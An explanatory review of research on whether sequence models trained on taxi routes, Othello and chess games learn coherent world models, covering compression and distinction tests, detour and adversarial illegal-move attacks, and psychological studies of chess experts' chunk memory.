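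### Reconstructed maps

Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 trips from each model to reconstruct the map its directions implied. Their program started with the real intersections and no streets, then followed each trip turn by turn. If a turn matched a real street, the program added that street; otherwise, it added a false one, choosing the street that let it follow the rest of the trip for as long as possible. In the main version, false streets could be at most half a mile long, and each intersection could have at most four outgoing streets.

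Even with this freedom, the program could not fit 1,987 of the random-walks model's trips. The resulting map had streets that left an intersection in one direction and ended up in another, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others.

A few scattered errors might also produce a strange map, so the researchers mislabelled random turns in correct trips at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from these trips was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not random. However, the comparison can't rule out a model that has the right map but sometimes loses track of its position, since that would also cause systematic errors. The trips were also unusual for the models. When the researchers chose origins and destinations uniformly, the share of valid trips fell from over 95 per cent to between 65 and 80 per cent.

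### Detours

The detour test measures whether a model can recover after being forced off its planned route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that kept the destination reachable. The table shows the share of trips that were valid.

| Training set | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
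| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Shortest paths in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, about a third of such trips will include at least one. About 30 per cent of the shortest-paths model's trips failed at that setting, so it seems a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

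The researchers also tried adversarial detours, replacing the model's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. This lowered the random-walks model's score to 0.93 at the 50 per cent setting and 0.51 at 75 per cent. These detours are still a fairly weak test, since each is chosen using only the next turn's probabilities, without a search for the sequences most likely to cause an error.

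### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. Different openings often lead to the same board.

Vafa and colleagues tested two models that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained in 2023, one on championship games and one on synthetic games played by the rules but without strategy. Earlier tests of next moves and internal activations had found little difference between them. The championship model scored 0.00 on the compression test and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random moves replaced the model's own at a rate of 1 per cent, 66 per cent of the championship model's games remained valid, and at 10 per cent only 5 per cent did. At every rate up to 50 per cent, at least 97 per cent of the synthetic model's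 games remained valid.

The synthetic games covered many more kinds of position, but there were also millions of them, compared with about 140,000 championship games. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The test boards also came from random games, which are less like the data of a model trained on expert games.

In a follow-up study, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that language models make illegal moves much more often when they have to generate two moves in a row instead of one. They trained seven models on Othello games, each with and without earlier training on ordinary text. With the full synthetic data, every version had an error rate below 0.1 per cent when it generated one move, and between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when it generated two. If the errors were independent, the two-move rate would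 be about 0.2 per cent at most. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that scoring one move at a time can hide weaknesses, though they don't establish why the second move is so much harder. From a separate comparison of the models' internal representations, they argue that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

### Logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also adapted the tests for general language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state was the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allowed. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave the same single arrangement as "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3". The researchers gave a model two equivalent sets of statements and asked whether each of up to five further statements was possible. The model failed if it gave different answers for the two sets.

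GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Across eight models, compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Newer models can still lose track of a state over long histories. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), models receive the starting state of a small simulated world and a list of events, and have to give the complete final state. GPT-5.6 Sol did so correctly 95 per cent of the time after one event and 13 per cent after 64. Every model also failed on some histories but succeeded on longer versions of them. This tests state reconstruction and doesn't show how a model would score on compression.

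### When a model knows the state but still fails

Beckmann and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the random-walks model had learned an incoherent map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested. When they altered the activations to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose a turn that suited the new one, so it was using this information to navigate.

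In the compression test, the model failed on 94 of the 146 pairs examined. Yet in all 146, its activations at the end of both routes represented the correct, shared intersection. The failures came later, when the model lost track of its position during the long continuation.

To check this explanation, the researchers kept the same 60 pairs of equivalent 12-turn routes and changed only the destination, which did not affect their equivalence. When the destination was one to four turns away, the compression score was 0.983 and the rate of illegal turns was 0.06 per thousand. When it was 61 to 99 turns away, the score fell to 0.167 and the rate of illegal turns rose to 9.18 per thousand.

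The scoring rule strengthens this effect. At the greatest distances, a typical continuation had 85 tokens, so 30 continuations require about 2,550 checks, and a single failure gives the pair a score of 0. If a model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each check, only about 8 per cent of pairs would pass.

Beckmann and colleagues also strengthened the model's internal signal for the correct intersection after every turn. This raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691, so errors in tracking the current intersection explain some of the model's failures, but perhaps not all.

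Their results make a low compression score weaker evidence that the model has learned a wrong map, but the model's outputs still fail Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovering the domain. For the models trained on shortest paths, internal inspection and the behavioural tests largely agree. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the current intersection with 90 per cent accuracy for only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-paths model and 17.1 per cent in the noisy shortest-paths model.

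A benchmark can partly separate these causes using only the model's behaviour. If the tester keeps the histories fixed and reports compression scores for several continuation lengths, a model that cannot match equivalent histories should score poorly even on short continuations, while one that fails to track the state later on should do well on them. Reporting the rate of illegal moves at each length would also help.

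### The threshold and the need for known rules

The choice of ε has a large effect on the scores. In a smaller run with the random-walks model, Vafa and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001 raised compression precision from 0.16 to 0.46, 0.79 and 0.99. Distinction recall stayed at 0.97 or above for the first three thresholds but fell to 0.11 at the lowest, because the model then accepted almost every continuation. No threshold gave perfect scores on every measure, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the model had not fully recovered the map. But its failure on about half the states is specific to a threshold of 0.01, and it scores considerably better at 0.0001.

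A fixed threshold is also a problem for chess models trained on human games. The order of moves is evidence about who is playing, so a good predictor of human moves should give somewhat different probabilities after 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 and 1.d4 e6 2.e4 d5, which reach the same position. If the model gives a legal move a probability of 1.1 per cent after one sequence and 0.9 per cent after the other, the pair fails at ε = 0.01, even if the model has tracked the position perfectly. A tester can reduce this problem by training the model on random legal games, or by asking it which moves are legal, as in the logic puzzles.

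The tester must also already know an automaton for the domain to find equivalent histories and calculate the true boundary. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Keyon Vafa gave this as the reason for choosing street maps and Othello. Many domains have hidden or random elements that such an automaton leaves out. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) extends the underlying theory to some of these. It treats two histories as equivalent if an agent with limited memory and a limited number of steps could never tell them apart from what it observes.

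### Whether a useful model must pass

The shortest-paths model gave excellent directions when there were no detours, so a model can be useful without passing either test. Vafa and colleagues base their case for the tests on how models perform when conditions change. Among the models trained on their three training sets, the one with the best compression and distinction scores also handled detours best.

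That relationship is weaker for compression alone. The random-walks model failed half the compression pairs, yet 97 per cent of its trips were valid when half its turns were open to replacement. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. A standard Transformer scored 0.65 on compression, and 85 per cent of its trips were valid with detours at a rate of 75 per cent. When the researchers also trained a model to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 0.71 and 95 per cent. But a model trained with another method, JTP, scored 0.32 on compression, and 87 per cent of its trips were valid, slightly more than for the standard Transformer. A developer who needs a model to handle detours should therefore test it on detours as well as on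 equivalent histories.

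## Searching for valid sequences that produce errors

An average over sampled games can make a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a chess model's moves are legal 99.75 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it has about an 84 per cent chance (0.9975⁷⁰) of making 70 moves without one. But the errors may be concentrated in positions that sampled games rarely reach. A model could fail every time a pawn promotes to a knight, and its average would barely drop, because players almost never choose that promotion. An opponent who knew about the weakness could still steer games towards it.

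Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studies game simulators written by language models and calculates how easily random sampling misses such a gap. If a rule matters in a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that *N* independent games all miss it is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. In his example, a small board game has a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of those between competent programs. A check with 20 random games would miss this rule 60 per cent of the time, and one with 100 games would miss it 8 per cent of the time. A simulator without the tiebreak rule passed a random check with 100 per cent accuracy, but a player that planned its moves with such a simulator scored 40.4 per cent against one that used the correct rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when both used the correct rules.

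### An adversary that plays only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity look for these gaps with an adversary, a program designed to make a model fail. It plays White against a chess model, making only legal moves. If the model replies with an illegal move, the game is a counterexample to the model's soundness. The tester needs a program that checks legality but, unlike Vafa and colleagues in their compression and distinction tests, doesn't need to find equivalent histories or choose a probability threshold.

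After a history *s*, the adversary gives each legal move *a* a score *f*(*s*, *a*) and plays the move with the highest score:

*a*\* = arg max *f*(*s*, *a*), over all *a* ∈ *W*(*s*)

Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of setting the score. In the formulas, *sa* is the history *s* followed by the move *a*.

- *Random moves*: the score is a random number.
- *The model's own moves*: *f* = *M*(*a* | *s*). White plays the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability.
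- *Adversarial detours*: *f* = −*M*(*a* | *s*). White plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, as in the detour test for taxi routes.
- *Board-state attack*: *f* = *L*(*sa*), where *L* is a linear probe's error in reading the board.
- *Illegal-move attack*: *f* = max *M*(*b* | *sa*), over all *b* ∉ *W*(*sa*). White plays the move after which some illegal reply *b* has the highest probability.

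Suppose the adversary in the illegal-move attack is playing White and has two legal moves. After the first, the model's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 2 per cent, and after the second it has 15 per cent. The adversary plays the second, even if that move loses a queen. If a legal reply has a probability of 60 per cent, the model still answers legally, and the adversary repeats the calculation in the new position.

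This attack takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as adversarial detours, because the tester must run the model after every legal move. It also requires the model's output probabilities. The board-state attack was often less effective than random moves, and it isn't a behavioural test because it requires internal activations.

The researchers ran each attack from 1,000 different ten-move openings from the model's training games. The *attack success rate* is the share of these runs in which the model made an error. With greedy decoding, every attack except random moves produces exactly one game from each opening.

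### Twenty-four chess models

Balogh and Jelasity trained models on six datasets. Three contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three, which they call curated, were Millionbase-500k, with high-quality games; Stockfish-8M, in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength; and Lichess-16M, with games between people. They removed every game longer than 150 moves, counting each side's moves separately.

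They trained four models on each dataset. One learned by ordinary next-token prediction. Another learned to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every legal destination of the chosen piece. This *legal-move training* uses a rules program to list the legal moves, so it supplies information that game records don't contain. The other two models each combined one of these methods with training a linear probe to read the board. Adding the probe made little difference to soundness.

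The table compares the share of legal moves in 10,000 unseen games with the attack success rate. This variant of the attack adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies instead of using only the largest. All figures are percentages.

| Training games | Next-token: legal moves | Next-token: attack success | Legal-move training: legal moves | Legal-move training: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
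| Random-500k | 96.34 | 100.0 | 95.39 | 100.0 |
| Random-2M | 99.14 | 99.9 | 98.62 | 99.9 |
| Random-10M | 99.86 | 99.4 | 99.85 | 96.7 |
| Millionbase-500k | 96.40 | 100.0 | 96.71 | 100.0 |
| Stockfish-8M | 99.77 | 64.4 | 99.91 | 98.5 |
| Lichess-16M | 99.85 | 48.1 | 99.98 | 95.1 |

A model's share of legal moves poorly predicts how well it withstands attack. The next-token models trained on Random-10M and Lichess-16M differ by only 0.01 points in this share, but the attack succeeded about twice as often against the Random-10M model. The Lichess model with legal-move training has the highest share of all 24 models, yet the attack still succeeded against it in 95.1 per cent of runs.

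The apparent benefit of more data also depends on the attack. When the number of random training games rose from 500,000 to 10 million, the success rate of random moves against next-token models fell from 95.4 to 67.3 per cent. The success rate of the original illegal-move attack fell only from 99.6 to 97.2 per cent. A tester who used only random moves would greatly overestimate how much the extra data had helped.

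All 24 models used the GPT-2 design with 86 million parameters. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 with the newer LLaMA design and found the same overall pattern, with somewhat higher success rates in many cases.

### From familiar openings to random ones

The next-token model trained on Lichess-16M looks fairly sound at first. From familiar openings, random moves produced an error in 10.7 per cent of runs, and the original illegal-move attack did so in about 38.5 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was keeping play close to the games in its training data. It had learned from people who were trying to win, so it gave high probabilities to a few sensible moves. Even if White makes strange moves, the model chooses half the moves and can often bring the game back to familiar kinds of position.

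To test this, the researchers replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones that were not in the training data. The table gives the attack success rates for this model, in per cent.

| Opening | Random moves | Model's own moves | Adversarial detours | Illegal-move attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7 | 28.7 | about 7 | about 38.5 |
| 20 random moves | 24.4 | 20.3 | 16.5 | 66.7 |
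| 40 random moves | 36.0 | 24.4 | 27.0 | 78.5 |
| 60 random moves | 49.5 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 86.4 |

After 60 random moves, 30 by each player, the illegal-move attack succeeded in 86.4 per cent of runs. The random openings were also longer than the familiar ones, so the comparison varies both length and familiarity. A tester could separate their effects by adding openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves from real games. Length alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the model was trained on many games much longer than 60 moves.

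The column for the model's own moves differs because it contains a different kind of error. Balogh and Jelasity also count a run as successful if the model outputs the end-of-game marker while legal moves remain. When runs started from familiar openings and White played the model's own moves, the model ended the game early in 21.2 per cent of runs and made an illegal move in 3.0 per cent. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns or both agree to a draw. The model may therefore be imitating resignation, which the rules of chess allow. In most other cases, including the illegal-move attack on this model, most of the errors are illegal moves.

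However, imitation can't explain every early ending. None of the random training games ended early, yet the illegal-move attack made the Random-10M next-token model end the game wrongly in 50.2 per cent of runs and play an illegal move in 44.5 per cent. A benchmark should report wrong endings and illegal moves separately.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, give a more favourable account of how chess networks handle unfamiliar positions. Their network of 270 million parameters consistently chose valid moves in situations very different from its training data, and it learned early in training to move only its own pieces. This result doesn't contradict the attacks on the Lichess model, because the networks and tests are different. Mészáros and colleagues designed their scenarios to reveal general failures, whereas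 Balogh and Jelasity's adversary uses a particular model's probabilities to choose every move against it. A network can do well on a large set of strange positions and still have errors that such an adversary could find.

### Random and curated training games

In the chess experiments, the next-token models trained on large curated datasets look safer than the one trained on 10 million random games. This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that models trained on random taxi routes or synthetic Othello games learned more structure than those trained on shortest paths or championship games.

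The choice of opening explains much of the difference. Vafa and colleagues' test items came from random games and random walks, which favoured the models trained on random data. Balogh and Jelasity started each chess model from its own training games, so the Lichess model began in positions that people often reach. When they started it from random openings, most of its apparent advantage disappeared.

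The Lichess model kept some of its advantage even after 60 random moves. The illegal-move attack succeeded against it 86.4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.2 per cent against the Random-10M model from its own openings. The Lichess model had also trained on more games. The variant attack succeeded every time against models trained on 500,000 games of either kind.

Game length may also contribute. Against random moves, games with the Lichess model lasted 50 moves on average after the opening, compared with 107 for the Random-10M model. The Lichess model probably won many of its games quickly, which left it fewer chances to make an error. A tester can check for this by reporting errors per move as well as per game.

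Soundness under greedy decoding also depends only on the model's most probable move, while the compression and distinction tests depend on all the moves it accepts. Balogh and Jelasity compared the legal moves with the moves to which a model gave a probability of at least 1 per cent. The two sets matched more closely for models trained on random games. A model can therefore learn more of what the rules allow from random games, while from human games it learns to rank a legal move first in the positions people usually reach.

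### Games longer than the training games

Many models failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. The effect was strongest for models given legal-move training on large datasets. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models lack an internal representation of the board that works regardless of sequence length.

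Another possible cause is that GPT-2 has separate learned parameters for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusts those for places beyond the longest training game. A model might have learned to update the board correctly but be unable to process a token at an unfamiliar place. LLaMA instead encodes a token's place by rotating internal vectors, which lets the network use the distance between tokens. LLaMA models also tended to fail around move 150, but some, especially those with legal-move training, could still predict legal moves after that point. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the different encoding is responsible.

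These late failures make some success rates look worse than they would in games of ordinary length. Random moves succeeded in 91.4 per cent of runs against the Lichess model with legal-move training, but its games lasted an average of 132 moves after the ten-move opening. This suggests many of the errors came near or beyond the 150-move limit. The next-token Lichess model has a much lower success rate partly because its games rarely last that long.

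Legal-move training made models harder to break early on. With 10 million random training games, the illegal-move attack's games lasted an average of 81 moves after the opening against the model with legal-move training and 52 against the next-token model. Yet the attack's overall success rate was higher against the model with legal-move training, at 99.2 per cent compared with 97.2 per cent. A benchmark should therefore plot the success rate against the move number and mark the length of the longest training game, so that readers can see which errors occur within the lengths seen in training.

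### The effect of decoding

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attacks using *top-k sampling* with *k* = 4. The model draws the next token at random from the *k* most probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always choosing the most probable. If a piece has only one legal destination, at least three of the four candidates are illegal, though their probabilities may be very small.

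For the next-token Lichess model, sampling raised the success rate of random moves from 10.7 to 24.6 per cent and that of the illegal-move attack from about 38.5 to 65.4 per cent. When White played the model's own moves, the rate rose from 28.7 to 62.3 per cent. Each sampling result is an average over three sets of runs. Sampling also raised success rates for most of the other models, except where they were already close to 100 per cent.

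The illegal-move attack succeeds against sampling as well as greedy decoding, although it tries to raise the probability of only one illegal reply. This suggests that it leads to positions where the model gives substantial probability to illegal moves in general. Testers should attack a deployed model using the decoding settings its users will have, because results from greedy decoding may understate the risk.

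### What an attack can prove

One counterexample proves that a model is not sound under the decoding rule the tester used. Anyone can check it by replaying the game with a rules program. A single counterexample doesn't show how often the model makes such errors in ordinary games or what causes them.

The type of error partly indicates its cause. If the model tries to move from an empty square or moves an opponent's piece, its representation of the board is probably wrong. If it moves one of its own pieces illegally, the cause may be a wrong representation of the board, incomplete learning of the rules, or both. The illegal-move attack produced more errors of this second kind than the other attacks did. Among these errors, next-token models trained on large curated datasets mostly made illegal pawn moves, while those trained on random games mostly made illegal king moves.

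An attack success rate measures how often one adversary produces at least one error from a particular set of openings. It does not measure the share of positions the model gets wrong or the chance of an error in normal use. If the 1,000 openings are a random sample, a rate of 86.4 per cent has a margin of error of about 2 points. That margin covers only the choice of openings, and a different adversary, decoding rule or maximum game length could change the rate far more.

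A failed attack is weak evidence of soundness. On familiar openings, adversarial detours succeeded in about 7 per cent of runs against the next-token Lichess model, while the illegal-move attack succeeded in about 39 per cent and its variant in 48 per cent. When the researchers let the model play both sides, it made an error in 42.7 per cent of games, more often than under the original illegal-move attack. That test counted errors by either side, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a sophisticated attack can miss errors that a very simple test finds.

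The illegal-move attack misses errors partly because it searches only one move ahead and follows a single line of play from each opening. White might have to make a harmless-looking move now to reach a position five moves later where the model makes an error. Searching every line would find such a plan, but chess has about 119 million legal sequences of just six moves from the starting position.

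Exhaustive search is possible in very small games. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon in which a deliberately faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from random play, yet a player relying on it lost every game. A systematic search exposed the fault after examining 17 states. He notes that the computation needed for such a search can grow exponentially in larger games.

If *N* randomly sampled games contain no errors, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that errors occur in fewer than about 3/*N* of all games from the same source, which is 0.03 per cent for 10,000 games. An adversary's failure to find an error gives no such limit, because its games are not a random sample. A benchmark should report both results, since the limit from random sampling doesn't apply to games in which someone is looking for the model's mistakes.

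## How recall experiments measure chunks in human experts

A chess model may obey the rules and track the board without having learned the patterns that experienced players recognise. Psychologists have studied these patterns in people since the 1940s, mostly by showing players a position for a few seconds and asking them to rebuild it from memory. *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1973) compares the role of chess in psychology to that of the fruit fly in genetics.

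### De Groot's brief-exposure task

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players and found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. The masters considered better moves, while the weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones.

De Groot found a large difference in memory between masters and weaker players. He chose positions with about 25 pieces from recent grandmaster games that the players didn't know, and showed each one for five seconds or less. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 pieces on the correct squares, and scores fell sharply below master level. When the same number of pieces stood on random squares, masters did no better than anyone else, so their advantage didn't seem to come from better general memory.

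Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, explained both results with chunks. Psychologists believed that short-term memory holds a small, roughly fixed number of items, but a single item can be a chunk, which is a familiar group. A reader remembers the word "knight" as one item, not six letters. If a master has room for about five items and remembers 20 or more pieces, each item must contain at least four pieces on average. On this theory, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the player uses the label to retrieve the chunk's contents from long-term memory.

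This calculation assumes that masters and beginners have the same capacity, and it doesn't identify the chunks. Chase and Simon therefore developed a way to find where one chunk ends and the next begins.

### Copying and recalling positions

Chase and Simon tested a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. The positions came from 20 published games between advanced players. Ten were middle games from about White's 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces, and ten were endgames from about the 41st, with 12 to 15 pieces. They also made eight shuffled positions by moving the pieces of real positions to random squares. Each player copied half of all these positions and recalled the other half.

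In the *copying task*, the position stood on a board to the player's left, behind a partition. The player had an empty board in front and a set of pieces to the right. Once the experimenters removed the partition, the player rebuilt the position as quickly and accurately as possible, glancing back at the original as often as needed. Chase and Simon filmed the session and timed each placement to a tenth of a second. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance, so they counted the pieces placed between two glances as a chunk.

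In the *recall task*, the player saw the position for five seconds before the experimenters put the partition back. The player then placed as many pieces as possible from memory, with no time limit. If the player made a mistake, the experimenters cleared the board and showed the position again, repeating this until the player got it right. They stopped earlier with shuffled positions, which were too difficult.

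Players can't look back at the board in the recall task, so Chase and Simon used pauses to identify chunks instead. In the copying task, players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces from the same glance, while placements separated by a look back were about three seconds apart on average. Chase and Simon therefore counted a pause of more than two seconds in the recall task as a chunk boundary. If a player puts down a king, adds a rook and three pawns at intervals of about a second, and then waits four seconds before placing a knight, the first five pieces form one chunk and the knight begins another. A threshold of 2.5 seconds would have given essentially the same results.

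A long pause might only mean that the player hesitated, so the researchers checked whether the pauses marked boundaries between chunks. They recorded which of five relations held between each piece and the next: one attacks the other, one defends the other, they stand on adjacent squares, they have the same colour, or they are of the same type. They compared the results with chance, calculated from every possible pair of pieces on the boards. The table gives percentages for some combinations of these relations in real positions, for the three players together.

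| Relations between successive pieces | Copying: same glance | Recall: short pause | Copying: new glance | Recall: long pause | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 2.8 | 3.1 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 32.0 |
| Same colour, adjacent, defending | 15.0 | 19.8 | 11.3 | 19.0 | 4.7 |
| Same colour and type, adjacent (mostly pawns side by side) | 16.4 | 21.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Same colour and type, adjacent, defending (mostly pawn chains) | 23.0 | 17.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

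Pieces placed within one glance or after a short pause were usually related in several ways. When a new glance or a longer pause separated two pieces, their relations were much closer to chance, except that players often continued with a neighbouring piece that defended the last one or was defended by it. Players seem to have used the pieces already on the board to remember the next one. Over all 16 combinations of relations, the same-glance and short-pause figures had a correlation of 0.89, and neither set correlated with chance. The groups are unlikely to be a product of the two-second rule, because two different ways of dividing the pieces gave such similar groups.

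### What the three players recalled

After one look at a position from a real middle game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. In endgames, they placed about eight, seven and four. On shuffled positions, scores were unrelated to playing strength, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

The master recalled 16 pieces, well below the 23 or 24 that de Groot's masters recalled. Chase and Simon thought the main reason was that some of their positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, which de Groot had avoided. They tried nine new positions from a book of chess puzzles, none of them in the middle of an exchange. The master's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent, the Class A player's from 34 to 49 and the beginner's from 18 to 33. The master recognised four of the nine positions but recalled them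 only slightly better than the others (83 against 79 per cent). With so few positions this is weak evidence, but it suggests that he wasn't relying on memories of particular games.

The results only partly fit the theory. If capacity is fixed, the master should recall larger chunks but not more of them. In middle games his first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Averaged over all the chunks in the recall task, the sizes were much closer, at 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9 pieces. The master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position compared with 5.7 and 5.3. His recall was therefore quite different from five chunks of four or five pieces each.

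Chase and Simon offered two explanations. The master may have organised several chunks into a larger structure, or he may have worked out some of the position from his knowledge of where pieces usually stand. The second is a problem for any recall test, because de Groot had found that a player can get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right by setting up an average master position. To avoid counting such guesses as chunks, Chase and Simon left out the last part of a recall if it began with a pause of at least ten seconds and then contained mostly errors, or if it had a series of errors with pauses of at least five seconds. But this rule misses correct guesses, and a master probably makes more of those than a weaker player.

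Most of the master's chunks were common configurations. He produced 77 chunks of two or more pieces in the middle games and puzzle positions, and 60 of them were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of the same colour.

A player needs a large stock of such patterns to recognise some in almost any position. In 1973 Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer simulation and extrapolation to estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. No experiment can count a player's chunks directly, so this figure depends on how their program stored patterns.

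### A small advantage on shuffled positions

Chase and Simon's recall task gave each of three chess players only four shuffled positions, too few to detect a small difference. When Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon combined 13 studies in 1996, they found that strong players do remember shuffled positions slightly better than weak ones.

Chunk theory predicts that experts will recall shuffled chess positions better than weaker players do. Shuffling breaks up most familiar groups, but a few appear by chance, such as two pawns side by side or a rook next to its king. Someone who knows 50,000 chunks is more likely to recognise one of these than someone who knows 1,000. Knowledge of openings and plans can't explain the advantage, because a shuffled position doesn't come from any opening or plan.

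Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, tested the prediction more widely with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. They found 45 studies, with 55 experiments and 1,401 participants, in which people with different levels of expertise had to recall fully shuffled material from their field. They excluded experts in memorisation itself. Experts did better than novices in 49 of the 55 experiments. If each group were equally likely to do better, the probability of experts doing better in at least 49 would be about one in a billion.

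Only 24 of the studies, with 28 separate samples and 903 participants, had enough data to calculate an effect size. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.51. For games alone it was 0.42. The average was also positive in the other fields, though not always statistically significant.

The true effect is probably smaller, because researchers are less likely to publish small studies with weak results. Sala and Gobet used a standard correction for this bias, which lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.29. This means expertise accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in recall, rather than 17 per cent. Leaving out unpublished studies may also make the count of 49 out of 55 too one-sided.

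The advantage may come from active search as well as automatic recognition. Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013), in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, propose that experts search shuffled boards for anything they can group, even patterns that could never occur in a game, such as three white pawns on a diagonal starting at a1. The researchers scanned the brains of 11 masters and 11 less experienced players, who watched a series of boards and reported when one was repeated. In the masters, shuffled boards produced more activity than normal ones in some areas associated with attention and working memory. But the masters weren't significantly better than the others at spotting repeated shuffled boards (89 compared with 86 per cent), so this experiment doesn't show that the search improves memory.

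### Templates and the CHREST program

The original chunk theory also didn't easily explain how quickly strong players store a position. Neil Charness found in 1976 that doing another task between seeing a position and recalling it did little harm to their memory, which suggests that they can put information into long-term memory faster than the theory allowed. In a later experiment, a chess master could, after training, reproduce up to nine briefly shown boards with over 70 per cent accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly, which is more than seven or so small chunks can hold. The theory also explained little about how chunks relate to the general descriptions players use, such as the name of an opening.

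Template theory, which Gobet and Simon proposed in 1996, addresses these problems by allowing frequently used chunks to develop into templates. A template has a fixed core and slots that a player can quickly fill with details. For example, its core might be a castled king with a rook and several pawns, with slots for the knights and bishops, whose squares vary from game to game. A template typically stores about ten pieces, and sometimes more than 20.

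Gobet and Simon implemented the theory as a computer program, CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures). It learns from positions in master games as follows:

1. The program moves a simulated eye around the board and takes in the pieces within two squares of the point where it is looking.
2. It sorts this pattern through a tree of tests, each of which checks some feature of the board, until no further test applies. The point it reaches in the tree, called a node, contains a stored pattern.
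3. If the stored pattern is incomplete, the program adds to it. If the pattern conflicts with the board, the program creates a new branch and a new node.
4. If a node contains at least five elements, and more than three of the nodes below it share the same square, type of piece or smaller chunk, the program adds a slot for that kind of information. The node then becomes a template.

Suppose a stored pattern has a king on g1, a rook on f1 and a pawn on f2. If the new position also has a pawn on h2, the program can add that pawn to the pattern. If the rook is on e1 instead, the new position conflicts with the pattern, so the program creates a separate node.

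In a simulated recall test, CHREST gets five seconds to look at the position. Its short-term memory holds three chunks or templates. Filling a template slot takes a quarter of a second and adding to an existing chunk takes two seconds, but creating a new node takes more than five. What the program can recall therefore depends mainly on the patterns it already knows. Templates are especially useful because the program can fill eight slots in the time it takes to make one addition to an ordinary chunk.

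Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015), in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, argue that a program is easier to test than a theory stated only in words, because a programmer has to specify every step. Their example is long-term working memory theory, a rival account by K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch. According to this theory, strong chess players can link pieces to squares quickly because they have learned a stable set of memory cues for the 64 squares. When Gobet turned the theory into a program, it recalled anything from 10 to 100 per cent of the pieces, in both real and shuffled positions, depending on the settings, so the theory would be compatible with almost any result. Gobet and colleagues admit that he may not have programmed it as Ericsson and Kintsch intended, but they see this as a further sign that the verbal theory is too vague.

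### Removing the last constraints

Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang proposed a different explanation in 1998, the *constraint attunement hypothesis*. They argued that experts remember more when the material has constraints that are relevant to the goals of the domain and that the experts know how to use. In chess, these constraints range from the number of pieces and the rules of movement to tactics and strategy. The more constraints the material has, the greater the experts' advantage can be. The hypothesis describes when experts will do better but doesn't explain the memory processes involved.

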